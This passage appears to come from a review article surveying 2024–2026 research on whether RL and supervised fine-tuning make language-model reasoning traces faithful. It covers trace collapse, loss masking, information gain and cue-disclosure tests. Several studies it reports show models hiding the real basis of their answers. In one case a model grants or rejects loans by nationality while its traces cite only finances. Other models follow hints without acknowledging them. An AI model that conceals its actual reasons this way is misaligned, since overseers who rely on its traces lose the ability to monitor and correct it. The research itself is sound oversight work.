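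A model may do without a trace because the question is easy for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered traces and let models continue from them. The models reached the right answer regardless on easy questions, but on hard ones they followed the altered trace even when it was wrong. Difficulty explained far more of the variation than the type of alteration did. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a related pattern using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, probes could predict the model's final answer almost from the start of the trace. On the harder science questions of GPQA, their accuracy began much lower and rose gradually.

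Easy questions can't fully explain Yu and colleagues' results, however. On eight tasks where CIR and SR ended near zero, average accuracy levelled off at around 30%. It rose further when they first fine-tuned the model on at least a few dozen expert traces, so better reasoning would have helped, but rewarding correct answers alone had not led the model to discover it.

### Other models and harder mathematics

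Yu and colleagues repeated the training with three more models. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its SR generally rose, so its traces became easier to follow without always becoming more important to its answers. The researchers had chosen the tasks to suit the 3B model, and the 7B model was already fairly good at them, so the comparison between sizes is uneven.

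Llama 3.2-3B, from a different developer, also showed low CIR and SR. After training, its trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle, was just "reasoning process here". It had copied this placeholder from the prompt's instructions for what to put between the tags.

The results were better on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. The 50-point mark therefore describes the ReasoningGym tasks and isn't a general threshold.

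Neither measure can detect wrong reasoning in a detailed trace that leads to the correct answer. One problem from this run asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The trained model's trace treats the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets 4.5. The region is really a square with diagonals of length 3, but its area is also 4.5, so the trace receives the same reward as a valid derivation.

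### When does rewarding answers favour sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training can improve reasoning despite such accidents. Their argument concerns averages. For a given question, let *p* be the share of attempts with a sound trace, α the chance that a sound trace leads to a right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's average advantages are:

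sound traces: (1 − *p*)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed traces: −*p*(α − β) ÷ σ

Suppose that 20% of traces are sound, and that sound traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Sound traces get an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed traces −0.24, so on average GRPO makes sound traces more probable. A flawed trace that happens to lead to the right answer still gets about +1.18, but more than twice as many flawed traces lead to a wrong answer, and each of those gets −0.85.

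The argument assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call the "Logic Prior". They expect this to hold for models that learned enough facts and logic before this training, but they accept that it can fail. A model may have a bias that leads to right answers through bad reasoning, and training would then reinforce that bias. The argument also requires many attempts, some right and some wrong, and it applies only to the questions used in training.

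Wen and colleagues' condition helps to explain Yu and colleagues' results. If a trace has no influence on the answer, the right answer is equally likely after a sound trace and a flawed one. Then α equals β, and both average advantages are zero. Rewarding answers therefore does least to improve the reasoning on tasks where CIR is close to zero. The two groups' findings are compatible because the reward can improve traces that already affect the answer, but does little to make traces affect the answer when they don't already.

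Wen and colleagues tested larger models on harder mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had a second model check each trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, the starting model could match the trained one in right answers if it had enough attempts at each problem. When they also required a sound trace, the trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts. The starting model had reached some of its right answers by luck. On one problem, it assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

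The advantage was smaller on easier benchmarks and disappeared on one made up largely of physics problems. After 400 steps of training, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for a typical question, about three in ten of the correct answers still had a flawed trace. At that stage nearly every attempt gets the same reward, so the advantages used to update the model vanish and training can't remove the remaining errors.

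The direction of training can also depend on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analysed a simplified model that builds an answer by choosing one operation at each step. Training makes an operation more likely if choosing it raises the chance of a correct final answer, given how the model currently handles the other steps.

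In their smallest example, the model receives a 1 or a 2 and then writes two digits. Writing 1 twice is always correct, while writing 2 twice is correct for half the inputs. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p*₀ at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*₀)/2. Writing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only when *p*₀ is above one-third. Below that, training makes writing 2 twice more and more probable, and accuracy gets stuck at 50%.

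A model can solve some tasks only by using its trace. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle with two chains of linked points, in which the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth can't solve long versions in a single step. They proved that rewarding only the final answer teaches a very simple model to follow the chain point by point, even though less efficient methods would earn the same reward. The proof requires enough easy examples, with starting points near the end of a chain, and without them the model learns practically nothing.

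Even if training favours a good method, the model may not use it on unfamiliar questions. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a short program and its output and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. After training, the model was right about 90% of the time on programs it had not seen, and in 85% of its traces it worked backwards from the output instead of guessing whole inputs. On three harder sets of questions, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its traces. On the hardest set, where inputs and outputs differ in length, accuracy was 6%, and in many attempts the model kept guessing until it reached the length limit.

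### Better traces that matter less

A trace can also become more informative while the model's answers depend on it less. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in models that rate the visual quality of images. Training rewarded Qwen2.5-VL models for scores close to the average human rating. Li and colleagues then replaced a model's trace with its own trace for a different image, or with the trace that its counterpart from before or after training had written for the same image. The table shows the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between the models' scores and the human ratings on a set of artificially distorted photographs.

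| Model | Own trace | Trace about another image | Counterpart's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.876 |
| 7B, after training | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.879 |
| 32B, starting model | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.792 |
| 32B, after training | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.659 |

The starting model scored images almost as well as the trained 7B model when it was given the trained model's traces, so the traces had become much more useful. But the trained 7B model itself barely depended on them. It did nearly as well with the starting model's traces, and only slightly worse with a trace about the wrong image. The trained 32B model depended on its traces more than the trained 7B model did, but less than its own starting model did.

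The starting models may not have needed informative traces either. When Li and colleagues replaced the traces with filler text or shuffled their words, no model's results changed much, although the starting models did follow misleading traces. Training therefore seems to have made the 7B model more robust to misleading traces, rather than to have removed a real need for traces.

Another experiment shows how readily an answer-only reward reinforces the wrong evidence. Li and colleagues added a cue to each prompt, such as a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source. They trained one model with cues that matched the human rating on about 90% of the images, and a control model with shuffled cues. When the cues matched the ratings in testing, the first model had a correlation of 0.881 with the human ratings, compared with 0.823 for the control. When they reversed the cues, the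 first model's correlation dropped to −0.027, while the control's was 0.819. Even a meaningless cue, the letter A or B, had a small effect of the same kind.

The starting model already responded to the statements about the source, and training with shuffled cues almost eliminated that response. The same reward could therefore strengthen or remove a shortcut, depending on whether the shortcut worked in the training data.

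Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a model instead. They followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open-weight model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR, during which its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. They measured the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a higher error score to a solution with an error than to a clean one. For one kind of error, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend. Results for the other two kinds were similarly flat.

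The same method did find a change at the final answer, where a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. On the reasoning steps, it was close to chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed which answers the model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors. This is weak evidence that accuracy can rise without better reasoning, because probes show what information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. The gain was also only 3.3 points, and the earliest checkpoint was from step 200, so the probes could not have detected any earlier change.

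## What does supervised fine-tuning do to reasoning traces?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts on the reasoning trace directly, whereas RLVR rewards the answer and affects the trace only indirectly. A model fine-tuned on examples with traces learns to imitate them, including their mistakes, while one fine-tuned on examples without traces learns to answer without writing one. Researchers have found that after SFT a model may stop writing traces, write less informative steps, or depend less on its trace when it answers. The evidence that SFT causes these changes is strongest for models that stop writing traces.

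### Models that stop writing traces

Organisations often adapt a small reasoning model to a specialised task by training it on questions and answers that include no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested what this does to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 2,674 chemistry questions, with example responses that gave an explanation and then the answer, but no separate trace. During training, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of programming tasks.

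A program sorted the responses by the state of the trace:

- **Valid:** the trace is complete, has some content and is clearly separate from the answer.
- **Empty:** the tags that mark a trace are there, with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** the program can find no trace at all.
- **Truncated:** the trace begins but never finishes, because the model reaches its length limit or simply stops.

These categories describe only the form of a trace. A valid trace can still be wrong, or have no influence on the answer.

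The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning. Examples that lack a trace use each model's default format. Most figures have a margin of error of 3 to 7 points.

| Model | Chemistry, valid traces | Chemistry, accuracy | GSM8K, valid traces | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, accuracy when the trace is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 28.9 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
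| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 → 59.2 | 23.8 → 19.9 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 96.9 → 92.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 → 0.2 | 32.4 → 54.5 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 34.0 → 53.5 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 |

On chemistry, three of the four models almost stopped writing valid traces while their accuracy rose by about 20 to 25 points. Accuracy alone would hide this problem, and a consistency test could miss it too. For example, the judge that Zhao and colleagues used for vision-language models automatically passed responses without a trace.

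Models that lose the trace may still write out some reasoning. The chemistry examples explained each answer, so the models may have learned to put a shorter explanation in the response itself. Part of the accuracy gain came from finishing more responses. Before fine-tuning, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses were truncated and had no usable answer.

Accuracy on valid traces can stay high while overall accuracy falls, because it excludes responses with empty or truncated traces. After fine-tuning, 60.2% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses had a valid trace and 98.4% of those were right, which accounts for 59.2 points of its 79.5% accuracy. Another 21.7% had an empty trace, and about 94% of those were right, which accounts for the other 20.3 points. The remaining 18% had truncated traces, which caused almost all the lost accuracy.

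Truncation explains Olmo-3-7B's much larger loss as well. It failed to finish 55% of its GSM8K traces, and in a run that Twist and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the unfinished traces stopped well before the length limit. But Llama-R1-8B's accuracy fell by 13 points even on valid traces, so it seems to have reasoned worse as well as produced fewer valid traces.

Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after. It judged 94% of the first group correct and 92% of the second. This is good evidence that the remaining valid traces stayed sound, but it doesn't show whether the model can still reason about the questions where it produced no valid trace, which may be harder.

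### How loss masking helps

A training example without a trace can have either an empty pair of tags before the response or no tags at all. A model's default isn't always the safer choice. Llama-R1-8B omits the tags by default, which eliminated its chemistry traces, but with empty tags it still wrote valid traces 70.9% of the time.

Loss masking changes which tokens the model learns from. SFT minimises a quantity called the loss:

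loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t* of the example, and *m*ₜ is normally 1. Suppose an example for the television question has an empty pair of tags followed by "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, so D". Ordinary SFT reduces the loss partly by making the closing tag more probable straight after the opening one. Masking sets *m*ₜ to 0 for the empty trace, so the model still learns to write the calculation and the answer but is no longer trained to leave the trace empty.

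The fairest test of masking compares models that were trained on the same examples, with empty tags, and differ only in whether masking was used. Twist and colleagues' results for that comparison are below, as percentages, first without masking and then with it.

| Model | Chemistry, valid traces | Chemistry, accuracy | GSM8K, valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 → 81.4 | 54.1 → 42.8 | 60.2 → 99.8 |
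| Olmo-3-7B | 61.5 → 61.9 | 22.9 → 20.7 | 79.7 → 69.3 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 70.9 → 61.7 | 43.2 → 41.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.0 → 75.4 | 51.4 → 44.3 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

Masking, which removes the training signal from a few tokens, kept the chemistry traces of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B from collapsing, but it also reduced their accuracy gains. This is strong evidence for a causal explanation in these two models. Masking didn't clearly help the other two. Llama-R1-8B did much better with masking than with its default format, but it did just as well with the empty tags alone.

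Masking also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays good. With masking, Llama-R1-8B kept a valid trace on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% before fine-tuning to 71.7% after.

A more expensive remedy is to add traces to the examples. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write them, and three of the models then produced valid chemistry traces at least 97% of the time. Olmo-3-7B did worse than with ordinary SFT, and its rate of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%. Twist and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier reinforcement learning may have interacted badly with SFT, but they didn't test this.

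The collapse also appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and outside chemistry, when Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on mathematics or code. Twist and colleagues ran each of these checks only once, however. It generally happened sooner with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger.

### Longer traces with less information per step

SFT on examples that do contain traces can change what the steps contribute. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures this with a score called information gain. GPT-4o splits a trace into steps, and a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B without further training, reads them one at a time. After each step, the researchers record the probability that this reader gives to the correct answer and convert it to perplexity, which falls as the probability rises. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. With *t* steps, the score is the average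 fall in perplexity:

information gain = (1/*t*) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Suppose the reader gives the right answer to the television question a 20% chance before the trace and an 80% chance after it. Perplexity falls by 3.75, from 5 to 1.25. The trace's information gain is then 1.25 if it has three steps but only 0.625 if it has six, even though the reader ends up equally sure. The perplexities between steps cancel out, so information gain depends only on the total fall and the number of steps.

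The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. For medicine, another model judged the answers, and the researchers also calculated a Knowledge Index, the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks.

| Model | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, information gain | Medicine, information gain | Medicine, Knowledge Index |
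|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.5% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 49.7 |
| After SFT | 51.9% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 63.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.7% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 60.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised accuracy in mathematics by 11 points, while information gain fell by about 31%. In medicine, information gain fell by about 44%, but the facts in the traces became more accurate. SFT also gave the highest medical accuracy, 6.2 points above the starting model and 4.6 points above reinforcement learning, although the percentages printed alongside those gains don't match them.

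SFT probably caused the lower scores, since each comparison begins with the same model, but it is less clear what the scores mean. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* attributes the decline to redundant steps, and under the formula, redundancy alone could account for it. In medicine, the whole decline would occur if the traces had 1.8 times as many steps and the same total fall in perplexity. A longer trace may therefore take more time to read without being any less informative.

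Information gain also depends on a separate reader, so it is closer to a test of whether the steps are sufficient to reach the answer than of whether the model's answer causally depends on them. Two older scores, which compare the wording of the steps with the question, barely differed among the three medical models.

When reinforcement learning followed SFT, average accuracy on five medical benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but average information gain barely changed, from 2.347 to 2.348. (The information gain averages are much larger than the figures in the table because they include a benchmark with scores above 9.) The traces may have improved in ways that information gain doesn't measure. In one case, the model had to identify the drug that caused a patient's hearing loss. It chose carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism after SFT alone, but correctly chose cisplatin after reinforcement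 learning.

### Answers that depend less on the trace

In an early study of causal dependence, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions. The models wrote traces only because they were prompted to, and only the mathematical examples used for fine-tuning included reasoning steps.

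They then ran the truncation test, cutting each trace after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, and a variant that replaced the later steps with filler. In a third test, they paraphrased the later steps. An unchanged answer is a good sign in this test, unlike in the other two, because it suggests that the model follows the argument and not its exact wording.

After fine-tuning on the medical or common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B became less faithful, on average, on all three tests. The pattern persisted when Lobo and colleagues varied the number of parameters that fine-tuning could adjust. The two GPT models changed little. But even before fine-tuning, GPT-4 usually gave the same answer when it kept only the first quarter of its trace, so its answers had less dependence on the trace to lose. The small effect on GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that larger models keep their traces faithful during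 SFT. The training methods also differed, since Lobo and colleagues trained a compressed copy of Llama-3-8B themselves and fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service.

One of their examples suggests how the dependence might weaken. The question describes a man with a painful eye and blurred vision. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B wrote six steps about his age, job, contact lenses and symptoms. After fine-tuning, it repeated at each step, in almost the same words, that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention. Cutting such a trace short removes almost no information, so the answer is unlikely to change. The truncation test alone therefore can't distinguish a loss of content from a loss of causal dependence.

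The trace from before fine-tuning wasn't faithful either. In it, the model concluded that the man had herpes simplex keratitis, but then chose herpes zoster keratitis. The trace also described a photograph that the model had never received.

In this study, the GPT models generally became more accurate after fine-tuning when they answered without writing a trace, but all three models became less accurate on GSM8K when they wrote one. Developers who tested only direct answers would have missed the decline.

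Later work gives reasons not to generalise from these results. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined methods that train models to write shorter traces, and measured faithfulness by whether a trace predicts the model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell in most cases, mainly because the answers became less consistent, not because the traces lost information. Some methods shortened traces by 40 to 65% without reducing faithfulness. The traces still mostly revealed when a change to the input had influenced the answer. SFT can also make answers depend more on the traces. Yu and colleagues found that SFT on a small set of high-quality traces, used to prepare a model for RLVR, raised both the causal importance and the sufficiency of the model's traces.

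### Useful examples with wrong answers

High-quality traces are hard to identify from their final answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solution: correct solutions written by people, model-written solutions with the right answer, and model-written solutions with the wrong answer. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% accuracy after training on the human solutions, 38% on the model-written solutions with right answers, and 40% on those with wrong answers.

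One of two proposed explanations is that text from a similar model is easier for the student model to learn because the student already assigns such text fairly high probability. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on a 500-question test rose from 17% to 20% when it was trained on a model's paraphrases of the human solutions to MATH problems instead of the originals. That difference is only about 15 questions, but paraphrasing also helped a larger Gemma model and three models trained on code.

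The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer can contain mostly sound steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten such traces by Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten traces with right answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted some combinations twice and missed others, but still reached the correct total of 9.

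Errors in training traces do lower accuracy when there are enough of them. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct-answer solutions and deliberately flawed ones, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy on the MATH test fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, and to 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before fine-tuning. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, training on traces with right answers gave 36% accuracy, compared with 16% for traces with wrong answers.

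The researchers controlled the training data, so these experiments provide good causal evidence about which examples raise accuracy. They don't measure whether the trained models' answers depend on their traces. They also show that keeping only examples with right answers won't remove bad reasoning from the data, and SFT then trains the model to reproduce that reasoning.

SFT on good solutions can also leave a model easier to distract than RLVR does. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on one mathematics dataset, both by SFT on another model's traces and by RLVR. The SFT model scored higher than the RLVR model on ordinary MATH questions but lower when the questions included irrelevant additions. This comparison doesn't show whether either model became worse than its starting model.

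### What changes inside the model

Some researchers have looked for an explanation in features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. To compare two models, they train a sparse crosscoder, a small network that reconstructs both models' activity from a single list of features. The models share a feature if it contributes equally to both reconstructions, while a feature that contributes to only one is specific to that model.

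*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, used this method on models after SFT on reasoning traces. It found that SFT adapted features shared by the starting and fine-tuned models to reasoning tasks, and suppressed features specific to the starting model. The researchers then repeated the training while blocking one kind of change at a time. The model still learned to reason when they protected the starting model's own features, but not when they blocked changes to the shared features.

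This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers intervened in training. It suggests that suppressing the starting model's features is an avoidable side effect of SFT. But the researchers were trying to explain what they call brittleness, by which they mean a severe loss of general performance, not being easily misled by an altered question. They also didn't link either mechanism to missing traces or to answers that ignore the trace.

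*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* supports the idea that training reuses existing features. It concerns backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers found a pattern of activity in Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which made that version backtrack. They conclude that the pattern partly explains backtracking and that other patterns probably contribute too.

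Reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's features less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models from the same starting point on the same data with each method. Most features remained shared in both cases, but SFT quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B shows what may be at stake:

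| Model | 500 MATH questions | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.0% | 77.6% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% |

The two trained models score within about 2 points of each other in mathematics, but SFT lowered the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 47 points. Both models had the same starting model and data, so the training method probably caused the difference. The role of the specialised features is less certain. Shi, Han and colleagues switched features off and amplified them to explain why reinforcement learning generalises. This gives causal evidence about those features, but not about the ones that SFT added.

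## Why do faithfulness tests disagree about models trained by reinforcement?

Some researchers find that reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces more faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed a cue that had changed its answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. But in *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) found that adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after supervised fine-tuning lowered their faithfulness score by more than 10 points in two families of models. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things and the researchers compared different kinds of models.

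### Disclosing a cue

Chua and Evans ran the disclosure test on MMLU questions with seven kinds of cue. A judge model checked each trace for a statement that the cue had changed the answer. Merely repeating the cue didn't count. In one trace that passed, a Qwen model wrote that "Mississippian" was the best answer to a question about a mound-building culture, but chose "Hohokam" out of respect for a professor's choice.

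The table gives disclosure rates for four of the cues, in per cent. The last column is the highest rate among the non-reasoning models.

| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B-Preview) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the "right" option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
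| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models did better on most cues, but their disclosure rates varied widely. When models changed their answers after a user asked "Are you sure?", almost none cited the question as the reason. A model that discussed everything in its prompt would disclose more cues by accident, so Chua and Evans calculated a score that also penalises a model for citing cues that had no effect. The reasoning models still scored higher.

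This is good evidence that those reasoning models disclosed more than those non-reasoning models, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model that scored 7%, were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base but in different ways, so V3 isn't R1's starting model. The Qwen comparison pairs a 32-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one, and Google hasn't said whether its two Gemini models share a starting point.

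Chua and Evans suggest that how the non-reasoning models were trained may explain part of the gap. Developers often train such models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward model has no information about whether a cue changed the answer, so it may score a confident argument higher than an admission that the answer followed the cue. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score responses instead. It gave higher scores to those that didn't disclose the cue. If real reward models do the same, DeepSeek-V3 may have learned not to disclose cues, and DeepSeek-R1 may have had less training of that kind.

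Disclosure rates also depend on what counts as disclosure and where the researcher looks for it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a strict rule like Chua and Evans's, under which a trace must acknowledge the cue as the reason for the answer. A test that accepts any mention of the cue will give higher rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its response to the user in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. Acknowledgements therefore appeared in about a third of the final responses but almost 90% of the traces.

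### Disclosure before and after training

Some results for reasoning models are less encouraging than Chua and Evans's. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that such models reveal their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. Li and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that rewarding outcomes raises accuracy without making reasoning traces faithful.

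Comparing checkpoints of one model gives stronger evidence about training than comparing released models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared checkpoints of a model trained on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each checkpoint wrong hints and examined the answers that followed them. Both explicit and implicit disclosure of the hints became less common as training continued. However, the model can follow hints on different questions at different checkpoints, so some of the decline may come from a change in the questions.

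*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, tested whether a model would disclose a rule it had learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to approve or reject invented loan applications. The "correct" decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, but the prompt didn't state this rule. After training, about 99.5% of the model's decisions followed the rule, but the model never gave nationality as a reason in its traces. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarising the application.

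The traces gave financial reasons instead. For one 65-year-old applicant, yearly expenses exceeded income by $1,090. When the applicant was Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and approved the loan. When the researchers changed only the nationality to American, the model cited the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and rejected the loan.

To test whether the model had based its decision on nationality alone, with the trace playing no part, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality. They swapped the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace fixed and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. Nationality had mostly affected the decision by changing what the model wrote about the applicant's finances. The decisions therefore depended causally on the traces, even though the traces omitted the real reason.

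The study also suggests why disclosure rises in some training runs and falls in others. The researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on other attributes, such as age, education and income. Disclosure tended to rise if traces that used the attribute were more likely to end in the right decision before training, and to fall if they were less likely. The model rarely gave nationality as a reason before training, so there were almost no such traces to reinforce. The changes in disclosure were small, though, and the experiments used one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender.

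*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also compared disclosure with a cue's influence inside the model. It used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Across 30 traces, the correlation between disclosing a cue and its measured influence was 0.006. In the nine cases where the cue had changed the answer, the correlation was 0.577, but with so few cases that could easily be chance. The researchers left the question open.

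### Scrambling and deleting steps

*Correlation or Causation* tests causal dependence in two ways. In one, the researchers replace a model's written steps with random ones and measure how much accuracy falls. In the other, they keep the steps fixed but add a false hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. They report each effect as a share of the largest possible fall. If accuracy falls from 99% to 65.2%, for example, the effect is 33.8 ÷ 99, or about 34%.

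The study counts a task as ideal if random steps have a statistically significant effect and the false hint doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained with RLVR, met this standard on five of six tasks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces each met it on three.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 2,000 steps, and the number of ideal tasks rose from one to four. The separate effects, in per cent, show where the improvement came from:

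| Task | Random steps, before → after | False hint, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3 → 93.8 | 7.2 → 20.4 |
| Multiplication | 72.3 → 72.4 | 6.3 → 9.0 |
| MATH | 90.2 → 72.9 | 13.1 → 0 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9 → 39.2 | 11.2 → 1.5 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1 → 46.0 | 3.8 → 0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3 → 27.7 | 3.1 → 1.9 |
| **Average** | **61.2 → 58.7** | **7.5 → 5.5** |

Random steps already had a significant effect on all six tasks before training, so the new ideal tasks became ideal only because the false hint had less effect. On average, the model's answers depended slightly less on its steps after training. On most tasks, the model became more resistant to a hint that bypassed those steps, which is a gain in robustness as much as in faithfulness.

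The count of ideal tasks also depends on how many questions each task has. Before training, a hint effect of 3.8% on FOLIO's 204 questions wasn't significant, but a smaller effect of 3.1% on LogiQA's 600 questions was.

Training had a larger effect when it began from Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which had not learned to follow instructions. The average effect of random steps on the same six tasks rose from about 41% to 65%, and the effect on addition rose from 5% to 98%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's answers depend more on its steps, particularly if the answers depended little on the steps at first. But Yu and colleagues found no general rise in causal importance when they trained a Qwen model of the same size on puzzles.

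Results for DeepSeek-R1 also depend on which text the researchers alter. The model writes a long trace, then a shorter explanation, and then its answer. Randomising the trace caused at most 1.9% of the possible fall in accuracy, while randomising the explanation had an effect of 8% to 72%. The trace may still have contributed to the answer, because the researchers kept the original explanation when they randomised the trace, and anything the model had worked out in the trace could still reach the answer through that explanation.

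Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence of reasoning at a time and record how often the answer changes, a rate they call necessity. They also give the model each sentence alone and record how often it reaches the same answer. They tested 16 large models and conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter. Their comparisons within companies show the following rates of necessity:

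| Company | Model | Sentiment of film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
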